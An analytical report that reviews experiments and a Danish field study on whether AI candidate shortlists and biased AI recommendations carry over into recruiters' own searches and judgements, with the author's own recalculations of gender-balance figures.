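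In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people with the AI misjudged 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI. While the AI was on, the assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong and the unassisted group 6%. After the AI was switched off, the assisted group got 18% wrong and the unassisted group 5%.

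In the third experiment, 197 participants worked both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong, then 33% when they worked alone, a drop that was not statistically significant. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, then 37% with the AI, so doing the task well alone first did not protect them. About 81% of participants reported noticing mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

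Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The error rates on the other samples support the second explanation. If people were just being careless, they should have made mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells as well as those with 40%, since the two are about as hard to judge. But the AI had been right about the 60% samples, and formerly assisted participants got only 1–2% of them wrong.

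A shifted dividing line fits the results better. If the rule is that more than 50% dark cells means "positive", someone who has learned from the AI to say "positive" from 40% upwards will misjudge the 40% samples but judge the 30% and 60% samples correctly. She will also call samples with equal numbers of both colours positive. The experiments included five such ambiguous samples. In the third experiment, people who had just worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

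Participants probably varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, the error rate after the AI was switched off averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which suggests that some participants repeated the AI's error often and many hardly at all. The unassisted phase came immediately after the assisted one, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

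The basic result has held up so far. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 86 medical students. Once again, those who had used the AI made more of its errors after it was gone. In their 2026 study of warnings, Vicente and Matute compared 243 people in three groups. In the unassisted phase, error rates on the critical samples were 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for those who had first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and 6% for those who had never had the AI.

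Because the warned group did not differ significantly from the people without AI, the researchers conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this experiment doesn't establish whether a warning helps. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference, with error rates of 32% and 35%. All these studies used the same artificial task and came from overlapping teams.

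*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides independent evidence from different tasks. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the AI chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

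The researchers focused mainly on the first answers, which people gave before they saw the AI's answer for that set. Before working with the AI, participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The figure rose to 56.3% while they worked with it and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other humans' answers instead of the AI's showed no significant change.

This matters for human-first review because every participant recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Each first judgement was therefore independent of the AI's answer to that item, but the AI's answers to earlier items still influenced it. A reviewer who judges hundreds of cases this way could gradually adopt the AI's bias while still appearing independent.

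People can pick up accuracy as well. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An AI that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on roughly 8% of its bias. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate AI had influenced them more, although the two AIs had effects of about the same size.

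Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment that is closer to a male-heavy shortlist. They showed 100 people sets of six photographs, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some participants looked at portraits of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. These participants chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the portraits and 38.2% afterwards. Their choices of women, combined across the three groups, fell from 46.3% to 41.6%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, women's share rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.2%.

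However, participants were asked who was likely to be a financial manager, and someone who took the portraits as information about the world could reasonably change her answer. A recruiter instead has to decide who would do the job well, and has a CV to read. The second round also came right after the portraits, and Glickman and Sharot note that they did not test how long the effects last.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers' faces. Stereotyped AI suggestions made their choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that went against gender stereotypes reversed the bias. But the suggestions were on the screen when people chose, so the experiments can't show whether either effect continues once the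 suggestions are gone.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is thin and mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions about a kidney condition in children. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, many participants first followed an adviser and then moved back towards their original position. This return was especially clear when the adviser was human. People may hold moral convictions more firmly than a rule about coloured cells, and recruiters probably hold their idea of a good candidate with a firmness somewhere in between.

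### Forecasts for a recruiter's own search

Suppose an AI shortlist has 70 men and 30 women, and a recruiter picks ten people from it, then finds another ten herself. The research supports several conflicting predictions about the second ten.

She may find more candidates like those on the list. The carry-over experiments suggest this, and so does design fixation if she takes her keywords from the listed CVs. Group contrast would add to the effect if the listed men looked stronger on average than the listed women. But Vicente and Matute's participants saw a clear label on every sample, and the AI made the same mistake ten times. A shortlist doesn't label women as unsuitable, so she has less of a rule to learn.

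She may also compensate for the imbalance. If she notices that only three of the first ten candidates are women, and she wants ten women among her 20, she needs seven in the second ten. She could also compensate without noticing. Because contrast is stronger between similar candidates, a list of excellent men should lower her opinion of the next man more than her opinion of the next woman, while a list of mediocre men should raise her opinion of the next man more.

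Alternatively, her search may become narrower without favouring either gender. Part-list cueing and fixation both predict fewer and more conventional search terms, so the people she finds would resemble those on the list in job title, employer or training. Women's share would then depend on how many women have such careers. In a field where men and women use different titles for similar work, a narrower search could reduce women's share considerably, even if she never thinks about gender.

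Finally, the list may not change her behaviour at all. She may have a detailed job description from the client and a fixed routine for turning it into keywords, and the contrast with the last CV she read may fade within minutes. Even then, the list can change her results, because it removes some candidates from the pool she searches. If the database holds 200 suitable people, half of them women, and the list leaves 30 men and 70 women, a search that ignores gender will find 70% women. With 2,000 suitable people, the same search will find 51% women.

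A high share of women among the people she finds is therefore weak evidence that she compensated for the list. To tell the forecasts apart, a study would have to compare searches for similar vacancies with and without a list, count the suitable people left in the database, and check how closely her keywords match the CVs she had just read.

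## What did the study of Danish recruiters find?

Jobindex's records allow part of this comparison, because recruiters checked the AI's list for some vacancies and skipped it for others. Recruiters completed 66,654 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers excluded the vacancies that more than one recruiter had worked on, about 11%, and analysed the remaining 58,765. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for 21,695.

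Jobindex set the list at 100 CVs because recruiters had previously looked at about that many per vacancy. The AI system compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV and predicts how well they match. Jobindex trained it on replies from candidates whom recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs. The ordinary search engine, which recruiters use after the list or instead of it, has no AI features.

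For the average vacancy, recruiters viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people. About 15% of those contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not answer. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired, so the study can only show who hears about a job.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender in the search results. Kaya and Bogers used the gender that candidates had stated before Jobindex stopped asking in September 2021, and inferred it from first names for most of the others. The trends were the same when they used only stated gender.

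A résumé can reveal gender even without a name. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, collected résumés from applicants to American IT firms and matched men with women of similar skills, education and experience. They removed names, hobbies and words such as "waitress", then trained a language model to predict the applicant's gender. Given one man's résumé and one woman's, the model would correctly tell them apart about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A recruiter skimming search results probably notices much less, but she may still have some idea of how many of the candidates are women.

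### What the CDP ratio measures

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with the conditional demographic parity ratio, or CDP ratio. It divides women's selection rate by men's within a defined pool:

CDP ratio = (women selected / women in the pool) / (men selected / men in the pool).

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio below 1 means women are under-selected. They chose this measure after interviewing 40 recruiters, other Jobindex employees, job seekers and company representatives. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports that most of them thought a fair list should first of all contain qualified people. One said that for a job with 25 qualified candidates, five of them women, it would be normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman.

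Suppose a recruiter follows that rule and contacts two women and eight men. Within the qualified pool, the ratio is (2/5) / (8/20) = 1. But if the pool is a whole database of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same ten contacts give a ratio of (2/1,000) / (8/1,000) = 0.25.

The main results of the Jobindex study use the second kind of pool, which is every CV that recruiters could search that month, whatever the person's occupation. The ratio therefore depends on which jobs are vacant as well as on the recruiters. It can be far below 1 for a batch of electrician jobs even if every qualified woman has the same chance as every qualified man.

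### The results

The AI's lists had an average ratio of 0.642. If recruiters had contacted the same number of candidates per vacancy but chosen only the AI's top picks, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves reached 0.813.

The table shows how the ratio changed from the CVs that appeared on a recruiter's screen (viewed) to those she opened (clicked) and then to the people she contacted. The last column is this report's own conversion, which assumes a database with equal numbers of women and men.

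| | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted | Women per 100 people contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, list skipped | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 | 45 |
| Choices from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 | 44 |
| Search after the list | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 | 47 |
| List and later search together | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 | 46 |

Searches that followed the list were more balanced (0.876) than searches without it (0.813). The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) but small in practice. A recruiter who finds 20 people by searching would contact about one more woman for every three vacancies.

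For both stages together, the ratio was 0.854, which is 0.041 higher than the 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, but that is 0.876 minus 0.813, so the figure probably belongs to the comparison of the two kinds of search.

Jobindex did not seem to lose any replies because of the more balanced selections. Vacancies with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive responses, with a correlation of 0.067.

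Simple anchoring predicts a different result. The lists that recruiters checked had a ratio of 0.659, so they contained far fewer women than a random draw from the database would have. If these lists had led recruiters to think of the typical candidate as male, their later searches should have been less balanced than those of recruiters who skipped the list.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI together produce a better gender balance than either does alone. They think looking through the list influences recruiters to make their own searches fairer. They also suggest that recruiters may be aiming for a more diverse selection, consciously or not, and that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices, because the gender ratio rises from the candidates viewed to those clicked on to those contacted.

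The ratio of women to men could rise from viewed to contacted without any scrutiny, though, because Kaya and Bogers pooled all the vacancies in a month before calculating it. Suppose a month has two vacancies and the database is half women. For an engineering job, a recruiter views 20 women and 180 men and contacts 10% of each. For an office job, she views 20 women and 20 men and contacts half of each. She treats women and men identically for both jobs, but the ratio rises from 40/200 = 0.20 among the people she views to 12/28 = 0.43 among those she contacts. This happens whenever recruiters have to view more CVs to find each person worth contacting for male-dominated vacancies.

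Kaya and Bogers say that they could not establish how the list affects the later search, and that their results may not apply to other companies or countries. No outsider has checked the data, because only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to them. The IT University of Copenhagen lists Jobindex as the lead partner of FairMatch, the publicly funded project that supported the study. Jobindex benefits from the conclusion that its recruiters and its AI work well together, although Kaya and Bogers also report that the AI under-recommends women.

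### Recruiters chose which lists to check

The most serious problem is that recruiters chose which lists to check instead of checking a random selection. Kaya and Bogers compared checked and skipped vacancies month by month, which removes the influence of busy seasons and database changes. But within a month, recruiters may still have checked the list for one kind of job and skipped it for another.

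When Kaya and Bogers limited the pool to CVs in the same job category, the ratio for contacted candidates ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Recruiters over-selected women in only 13 of the 87 categories. Surprisingly, they under-selected women in childcare (0.73), where women have 64% of the CVs, and over-selected them in executive management (1.39), where men have 75%.

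The calculations from here on are this report's, not Kaya and Bogers's. They are rough checks on the published averages and cannot replace an analysis of individual vacancies, but they show how large the problem could be.

In the electrician category, women have 19% of the CVs and the ratio is 0.59, so about 12 of every 100 people contacted are women. In the category for secretaries and receptionists, women have 78% of the CVs and the ratio is 1.01, so about 78 of every 100 people contacted are women. Suppose Jobindex handled only vacancies in these two categories, contacted the same number of people for each vacancy and had a database that was half women. If 50% of the vacancies were secretarial, the overall ratio would be 0.81. If 53% were secretarial, it would be 0.88. That small change in the mix of vacancies could produce the whole difference between the two kinds of search, even if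 nobody recruited differently.

The AI's lists provide a way to check whether the mix really differed, because the system produces a list for every vacancy before the recruiter does anything. The average ratio of the lists was 0.659 for checked vacancies and 0.642 for all vacancies. The average for skipped vacancies must therefore have been about

(58,765 × 0.642 − 37,070 × 0.659) / 21,695 ≈ 0.613.

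The lists for checked vacancies had a ratio 7.5% higher than the lists for skipped ones, before the recruiters had done anything. The ratio for people contacted through searching was 7.7% higher when recruiters had checked the list (0.876 against 0.813). If the kind of vacancy affects recruiters' searches as much as it affects the AI's lists, then which vacancies recruiters chose to check explains almost the entire difference.

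The result for the AI's top picks is less clear. Their ratio was 0.710 for checked vacancies and, by the same calculation, about 0.680 for skipped ones, a gap of 4.4%. That would leave an advantage of about 3% for searches after the list. In absolute terms, this is a difference of 0.03 between two averages that the paper reports with margins of ±0.013 and ±0.017, so it may be only noise.

It is hard to say which comparison is better. The top picks are closer in number to the people recruiters contact, and they are probably better matches for the job. The full list better reflects the wider field a recruiter searches, but it may include many unsuitable people. Neither comparison shows how many suitable women were in the database.

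The choice of vacancies also casts doubt on the finding that combining the AI's list with the recruiter's own search gives the fairest result. The ratio for both stages together was only 5% higher than for skipped vacancies. This advantage becomes a disadvantage of about 2% after adjusting for the gap between the full lists, and shrinks to less than 1% after adjusting for the gap between the top picks.

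These adjustments are rough because they treat the published figures as simple averages over vacancies, whereas Kaya and Bogers averaged monthly ratios. Rounding alone could also put the 7.5% between about 7% and 8%. The larger uncertainty is whether recruiters' searches vary with the kind of vacancy in the same proportion as the AI's lists do. If the searches varied twice as much as the lists, the list would have made later searches less balanced.

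Even so, the figures make strong anchoring towards men unlikely. If the list had lowered the ratio of later searches by 10%, the choice of vacancies would have had to raise it by about 20% to produce the published difference. An increase of 20% is more than twice the gap between the AI's lists for checked and skipped vacancies.

The changes over time also suggest that the mix of vacancies matters. In checked vacancies, the ratio rose significantly over the 27 months for contacted candidates and all the other groups measured. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the strengths and weaknesses of the AI's lists. But the ratio of the lists also rose. Recruiters' learning can't change what the AI recommends for a given vacancy, and Jobindex never retrained the system, so either the database changed or the vacancies for which recruiters checked the list did. The full lists showed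 no significant rise across all vacancies, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Recruiters' attitudes to the AI also changed. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, a companion study by Kaya and Bogers of 41,390 vacancies over 17 months found that old habits and a lack of trust in AI initially limited recruiters' use of the list. The vacancies for which they checked the list early on may therefore have differed from those for which they checked it later.

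Differences between recruiters seem to matter less. Kaya and Bogers found that these differences accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance between vacancies. But a ratio based on about 23 people varies a lot by chance, so this figure could be small even if some recruiters consistently selected more women than their colleagues did.

How much time a recruiter has could matter more. Bogers and Kaya (2021), in *An Exploration of the Information Seeking Behavior of Recruiters*, watched five Jobindex recruiters at work before the AI system existed. Jobindex sold a light service, with at most an hour of searching per vacancy, and a fuller one with three to four hours. It tells recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods. If hurried recruiters skip the list and also contact the first suitable people they find, the hurry could make their searches less balanced.

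Researchers can avoid these problems by running a field experiment in which they decide in advance who gets recommendations. Horton (2017) did this in an online labour market in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*. Employers who received recommendations filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than a control group did. Horton found no evidence that they hired fewer people from outside the recommendations, and the extra recruits resembled the people employers found themselves. This suggests that recommendations need not displace an employer's own search, but it doesn't show whether they change the gender balance of that search.

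### The difference was already there in the search results

If the list did influence the later searches, the table suggests how. Dividing the ratio for contacted candidates by the ratio for viewed candidates shows how likely a woman was to be contacted relative to a man, once both had appeared on the screen. For searches without the list, the result is 0.813 / 0.687 = 1.18, so women were about 18% more likely to be contacted. For searches after the list, it is 0.876 / 0.754 = 1.16.

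Recruiters therefore favoured women among the viewed candidates by about the same factor whether or not they had checked the list. The difference came from which people appeared on the screen. Among viewed candidates, the ratio was already 10% higher when recruiters had checked the list than when they had not.

This makes some of the psychological explanations less likely. If recruiters had been contrasting candidates with impressive men on the list, or deliberately making up for the list, women's advantage among the candidates they viewed should have been larger after the list. It was slightly smaller. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two groups of vacancies differ and pooling them can distort the factors.

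Deliberate compensation also requires a recruiter to notice the imbalance. In interviews, Kaya and Bogers asked ten recruiters to imagine a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men. Some thought the list was unfair, and others defended it as a result of their own search criteria. None considered whether they could notice such a skew by themselves.

The list could still have influenced the search terms. When Bogers and Kaya watched five recruiters at work, two used search results as a source of new keywords, because job seekers often describe their skills in different words from the job advertisement. Two said the search engine's automatic suggestions gave them job titles they would not have thought of. An AI list could also supply new terms, because the AI system can match a CV to a job even when the two use different words, whereas the ordinary search engine mainly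 finds the words a recruiter types. If women in a field tend to use different job titles from men, a recruiter who picks up these titles from the list would find more women in later searches.

Bogers, Kaya and Gäde (2025), in *From Queries to Candidates*, provide some support for this idea. They analysed logs of nearly 18,000 search tasks and found that recruiters usually submit several queries, which become more complex. How they reword them suggests that they learn about the field while searching. The list may give them a head start, whereas part-list cueing and design fixation predict the opposite.

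But the choice of vacancies could also explain the higher ratio among viewed candidates. If recruiters check the list more often for jobs with many suitable women, more women will appear in their search results whatever keywords they use. The published averages cannot separate the effect of better keywords from that of a different mix of jobs.

### Candidates already contacted leave the pool

The list can also change the later search by removing people from it. Suppose 60 men and 40 women are suitable for a job, and a recruiter contacts eight men and two women from the list. That leaves 52 men and 38 women. She then picks ten more people without regard to gender, so on average she picks 4.2 women and 5.8 men. Measured against the original pool, the ratio for these ten is

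(4.2 / 40) / (5.8 / 60) ≈ 1.10.

Her search looks as though it favours women, but it only reflects the fact that she has already taken more of the men.

This depletion is probably weaker at Jobindex. The combined ratio of 0.854 is about three quarters of the way from 0.791, the ratio for choices from the list, to 0.876, the ratio for the later search. So roughly a quarter of the people contacted for checked vacancies, or about six out of 23, came from the list. In 2021, recruiters considered 50 to 150 search results ideal. If a search would return 100 suitable people, half of them women, removing six people with the list's gender balance would raise the ratio of a neutral search from 1 to about 1.015. With 50 suitable people, the ratio would rise to about 1.03.

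The effect could be larger if recruiters ignore everyone they have seen on the list, including the people they did not contact. If 1,000 people fit the search terms and half are women, the list would then remove about 60 men and 40 women, and a neutral search among the rest would have a ratio of about 1.05. This effect and the choice of vacancies would together more than explain the higher ratio of later searches.

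Depletion cannot explain why the combined ratio was also higher. In the worked case, the recruiter ends up with 6.2 women and 13.8 men, which gives a combined ratio of about 0.68, whereas 20 neutral picks without the list would have given 1. Her later search contains more women only because her choices from the list contained fewer. If depletion were the only effect, checking a male-heavy list should have left the combined ratio below the 0.813 for skipped vacancies, but it was 0.854. The choice of vacancies can explain a higher combined ratio, and so can a real improvement in how recruiters search.

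### Recruiters who skipped the list had still been shown it

The vacancies where recruiters skipped the list are an imperfect comparison group, because Jobindex shows the list at the start of every vacancy. A recruiter who skips it may still have glanced at the first few CVs. If a glance is enough to influence her, the ratio of 0.813 already includes some of the list's influence, and the study compares recruiters who read the list with recruiters who barely looked at it. The full effect of having a list, whether positive or negative, could then be larger than the published difference.

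She might also skip a list and go straight to her own search because, at a glance, the first few people look wrong for the job. The lower ratio for skipped lists would then partly reflect poor recommendations, not only jobs with fewer suitable women. That would make the adjustment for the choice of vacancies too large, and more of the difference between 0.876 and 0.813 could be a real effect of reading the list.

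Comparing these vacancies with ones from before the AI system would help only partly, because the search engine was already producing an initial list for each vacancy in 2021, based on its location and job category. All five recruiters whom Bogers and Kaya watched looked at the top of that list before changing the search, to get a sense of how many candidates there were and what they were like.

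## How does recruiting from a shortlist differ from an anchoring experiment?

Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology, yet the Danish figures make strong anchoring towards men unlikely. This may be partly because recruiters do something quite different from participants in an anchoring experiment. The table compares the two tasks, and its last column gives the predicted effect of each difference on anchoring.

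| | Anchoring experiment | Recruiting from a shortlist | Likely effect on anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see first | One number | A set of people, sometimes with scores | Weaker if there are no scores; contrast may reverse it |
| Information in it | Often none | Usually some | Stronger influence, but partly justified |
| Right answer | One, which the researcher knows | None known, and many attributes to weigh | Stronger |
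| Response | One estimate | Several choices, often 15 or more | Weaker |
| Freedom to ignore it | Little, because people must compare it with the answer | Often complete | Weaker |
| Participants | Mostly new to the task | Professionals who use the tool daily | Could go either way |
| Time | Usually enough | Often short | Little change in judgements, but more reliance on the top of the list |
| What counts as a good result | An accurate estimate | Good choices and a balanced group | Small effects can add up, or people can compensate |

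Several controlled hiring experiments are relevant to these forecasts. They resemble recruiting more than the wheel-of-fortune experiment does, and the researchers, unlike those at Jobindex, could decide what each participant saw.

### A list of people has an order but no value

In an anchoring experiment, seeing the figure 2,000 miles can pull someone's estimate of the Mississippi's length towards it. A list of 100 other people doesn't give a recruiter a value that her opinion of one candidate could move towards. She could still anchor on the candidate's rank, because the first person on the list looks like the one the AI rated highest.

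In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) tested how much rank matters. They asked 142 online workers in Europe to fill ten jobs each from lists of 10 or 20 fictitious candidates, choosing one or three per job. The candidates were about equally suitable for some jobs, such as driver, but varied widely in suitability for others, such as paediatric nurse.

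If people ignored rank and the candidates were equally good, half of the choices would come from the bottom half of the list. The actual share was 31% when the candidates were similar and 18% when they varied. A candidate in the top half was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one in the bottom half when the candidates were similar, and 4.6 times as likely when they varied.

The larger gap is weaker evidence of bias, because the better candidates tended to be near the top. The smaller gap is harder to explain by candidate quality, though the order still depended on ratings from other online workers, so the people at the top may have looked slightly better.

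Much of this effect could come from reading habits. Participants took 27% of their choices from the bottom half when the full profiles were already open, compared with 22% when they had to click to see the details. Having to click should matter much more to someone who reads from the top and stops after finding enough good people than to someone who anchors on rank. Such a reader would also favour the top of an alphabetical list. Telling half the participants that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants made no detectable difference.

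Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with recruiting experience work through lists while thinking aloud. Most read from the top down. Some kept the first strong candidate as a reference and compared the others with that person. This could produce a contrast effect, which would benefit the top of the list for almost the opposite reason to anchoring.

Once each name has a score, the task looks much more like an anchoring experiment. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of Manatal and Talenteria, two recruiting products that give such scores. The group's staff applied repeatedly for identical jobs with identical CVs, and the scores varied on both products. On Talenteria, they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

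Part of each score was therefore arbitrary, like a number from the wheel of fortune, but a recruiter who sees a single score can't tell which part. Researchers could use this inconsistency to measure anchoring. For example, the software might give the same CV a 5.5 on one attempt and a 7.5 on another. If recruiters who see the lower score rate the candidate 6.0 on average, and those who see the higher score rate him 6.8, the anchoring index is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The gap between the human ratings is then 40% of the gap between the software's scores. This wouldn't prove that the recruiters were irrational, since they had no way of knowing that the score was unreliable.

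*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interface can anchor reviewers on a model's score. It recommends experiments that randomise what reviewers see and compare their decisions with those of people who work without the AI.

### An accurate ranking can hide anchoring

A recruiter who ignores an AI may be making a mistake, whereas people in an anchoring experiment should usually ignore the anchor. In *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw a report on each candidate's interview with an AI, while others saw only the CVs. The candidates chosen by recruiters who saw the reports were substantially more likely to pass a final blind interview.

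The difference was large among finalists whose CVs had scored below the maximum for their role. When recruiters had the report, 62% of these finalists had at least mid-level ability in all three technical skills assessed, compared with 32% when they didn't. The finalists in the group with the report also had CV scores about six points lower on average, so the report had led recruiters to rely less on CV scores and more on a better signal.

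Langer, König and Busch (2020) compared AI-first and human-first workflows in *Changing the means of managerial work*. They asked 122 people, most of them students, to hire sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to one-minute recordings of six applicants and had to hire one. An automated ranking graded two applicants A, two B and two C.

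Thirty-six people saw the grades before the recordings. Another 44 chose an applicant, then saw the grades and could change their minds. The remaining 42 never saw the grades. The table gives the percentage of each group whose final choice was an applicant graded A.

| Round | No ranking | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 92 | 87 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 73 |
| 3 | 83 | 86 | 93 |
| 4 | 100 | 94 | 93 |
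| 5 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The ranking made no reliable difference to performance. In the first round, the two groups that saw it did somewhat better than the group without it, but the difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.08). The ranking also didn't save time. People who saw it first spent an average of 442 seconds on the first round, against 423 for people without it, so they apparently still listened to the applicants.

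The human-first group was more satisfied with its decisions, averaging 5.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.76 for the AI-first group and 5.72 for the group without a ranking. Its members' confidence in their ability to select staff also rose more. One likely reason is that the ranking confirmed people's first choice in 84% of cases. Langer and colleagues suggest that a less reliable ranking might have confused people instead of pleasing them.

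The experiment was a weak test of anchoring because the ranking was always right. Someone who copied it and someone who judged the applicants well would both choose an A applicant. Without a ranking, participants chose one about 87% of the time across the five rounds. If seeing the ranking first made people follow it blindly in half their decisions, an accurate ranking would raise their success rate to 93.5% (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 87), while a ranking that always put unsuitable applicants on top would lower it to 43.5%.

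The same habit therefore changes the result by 6.5 points in one case and 43.5 in the other. With about 40 people per group, the smaller difference is easy to miss. The task also became too easy. Participants earned one point for an A applicant and half a point for a B, and averaged 0.94 points. By the fourth round, everyone without a ranking was choosing an A applicant, so the ranking couldn't improve on that.

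The results suggest that people weren't following the ranking automatically. In the second round, 28% of the AI-first group chose a B or C applicant even though they could see the correct grades. In the human-first group, about 89% of final choices were A applicants. If "confirmed" means the first choice was already an A applicant, people switched to an A applicant in roughly a third of the cases where their first choice didn't match the ranking.

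### Equal candidates and a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used a biased AI instead of an accurate one. In this University of Washington experiment, 528 people recruited online had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. These four were equally qualified, while the fifth had experience in the wrong occupation. Each participant did the task once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations.

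For well-paid jobs, White candidates made up the majority of those chosen in 49% of selections made without AI. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended both White candidates and neither of the others, and fell to 9% when it recommended the other two and neither White candidate. For low-paid jobs, the group favoured by a severely biased AI made up the majority in about 85% of selections.

Based on these figures, the AI determined the majority in an estimated four decisions out of five, not nine out of ten. Anyone who chooses three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other, so someone who ignored the AI would still choose a majority from its favoured group about half the time. If a share *f* of decisions follow the AI and the rest are coin tosses, then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.90, which gives *f* = 0.80.

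That is still a lot of influence, but it is hard to call irrational because the candidates were equally qualified. Even slight trust in the AI is a reason to let it break a tie, and doing so doesn't lower the quality of the people chosen. Participants also had some reason to trust the AI, because it never recommended the unqualified candidate. They chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials, and the researchers excluded those 345 from the analysis. The harm was in the racial balance of the choices, which can't be seen in a single decision between equally good candidates.

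The number of places also matters. If participants could have chosen only two people, following the severely biased AI would have produced an all-White or all-non-White selection. With three places, the favoured group gets at most two thirds, and with four, both groups could have had equal shares. At 90%, White men made up about 63% of the people chosen. A recruiter who contacts 20 people has more room to add candidates the AI left out, as long as there are enough places for most of the good candidates.

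The experiment can't show whether the order mattered. The recommendations appeared alongside the CVs, so every trial with AI was AI-first. Their influence could have come from anchoring, automation bias or sensible tie-breaking. The trial without AI always came first, so the experiment couldn't test whether the AI's influence carried over to later unassisted decisions.

The only order that Wilson and colleagues randomised between participants was whether the hiring task came before or after an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with social status. Stereotypical choices were up to 13% less common when people took the test first. The University of Washington announced this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

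It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals, because the participants were members of the public. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* calls them recruiters, but when asked about their hiring experience, they most often answered "a small amount".

### Freedom to ignore the list

Participants in a standard anchoring experiment have to consider the anchor, but recruiters at Jobindex could skip the shortlist. Anchors that people merely happen to see have little or no effect in replications, so a shortlist that a recruiter closes at once should hardly anchor her.

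People who think they are ignoring an AI may still be following it. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues looked at participants who said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. These participants' choices differed from choices made without AI by an average of 4% when a severely biased AI followed common stereotypes about race and status, and by 49% when it went against them. Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Participants may have recognised and resisted the stereotypical bias but missed the other because they didn't expect it.

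Overruling a tool can also do harm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. This is only a correlation, and managers may make more exceptions when they have few good applicants. But the finding is still a reason not to treat a high rate of disagreement with a tool as proof of good oversight.

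The software can make the list much harder to ignore. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes optional screening rules in Talenteria that sort applicants by their AI match score. The testers set the rules to put applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 in a reject folder, those who scored from 6 to 9 in an interview folder and those above 9 in an offer folder. A recruiter who opens only the interview folder never judges the rejected applicants, so their problem isn't anchoring, and changing the order in which she sees scores and CVs wouldn't help them.

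Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports a similar problem in *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes*. Employers struggled to combine efficiency with meaningful human involvement, most noticeably when rejecting candidates.

At the time of the tests, recruiters also couldn't change the score Talenteria gave an applicant after an AI video interview. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override its match score, that it has since replaced its AI models, and that results from a free trial may not reflect the current product. It added that the software isn't meant to be the sole basis for hiring or rejecting an applicant.

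### Hurry and experience

Time pressure probably affects which CVs a recruiter reads more than how she judges them. Röseler and colleagues found that deadlines did not strengthen anchoring on numbers. But Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, and at that pace 100 CVs would take an hour and 40 minutes. Jobindex's light service allowed only an hour in 2021. A recruiter with an hour has to skim or stop early, and if she stops early, the ranking determines which candidates she considers.

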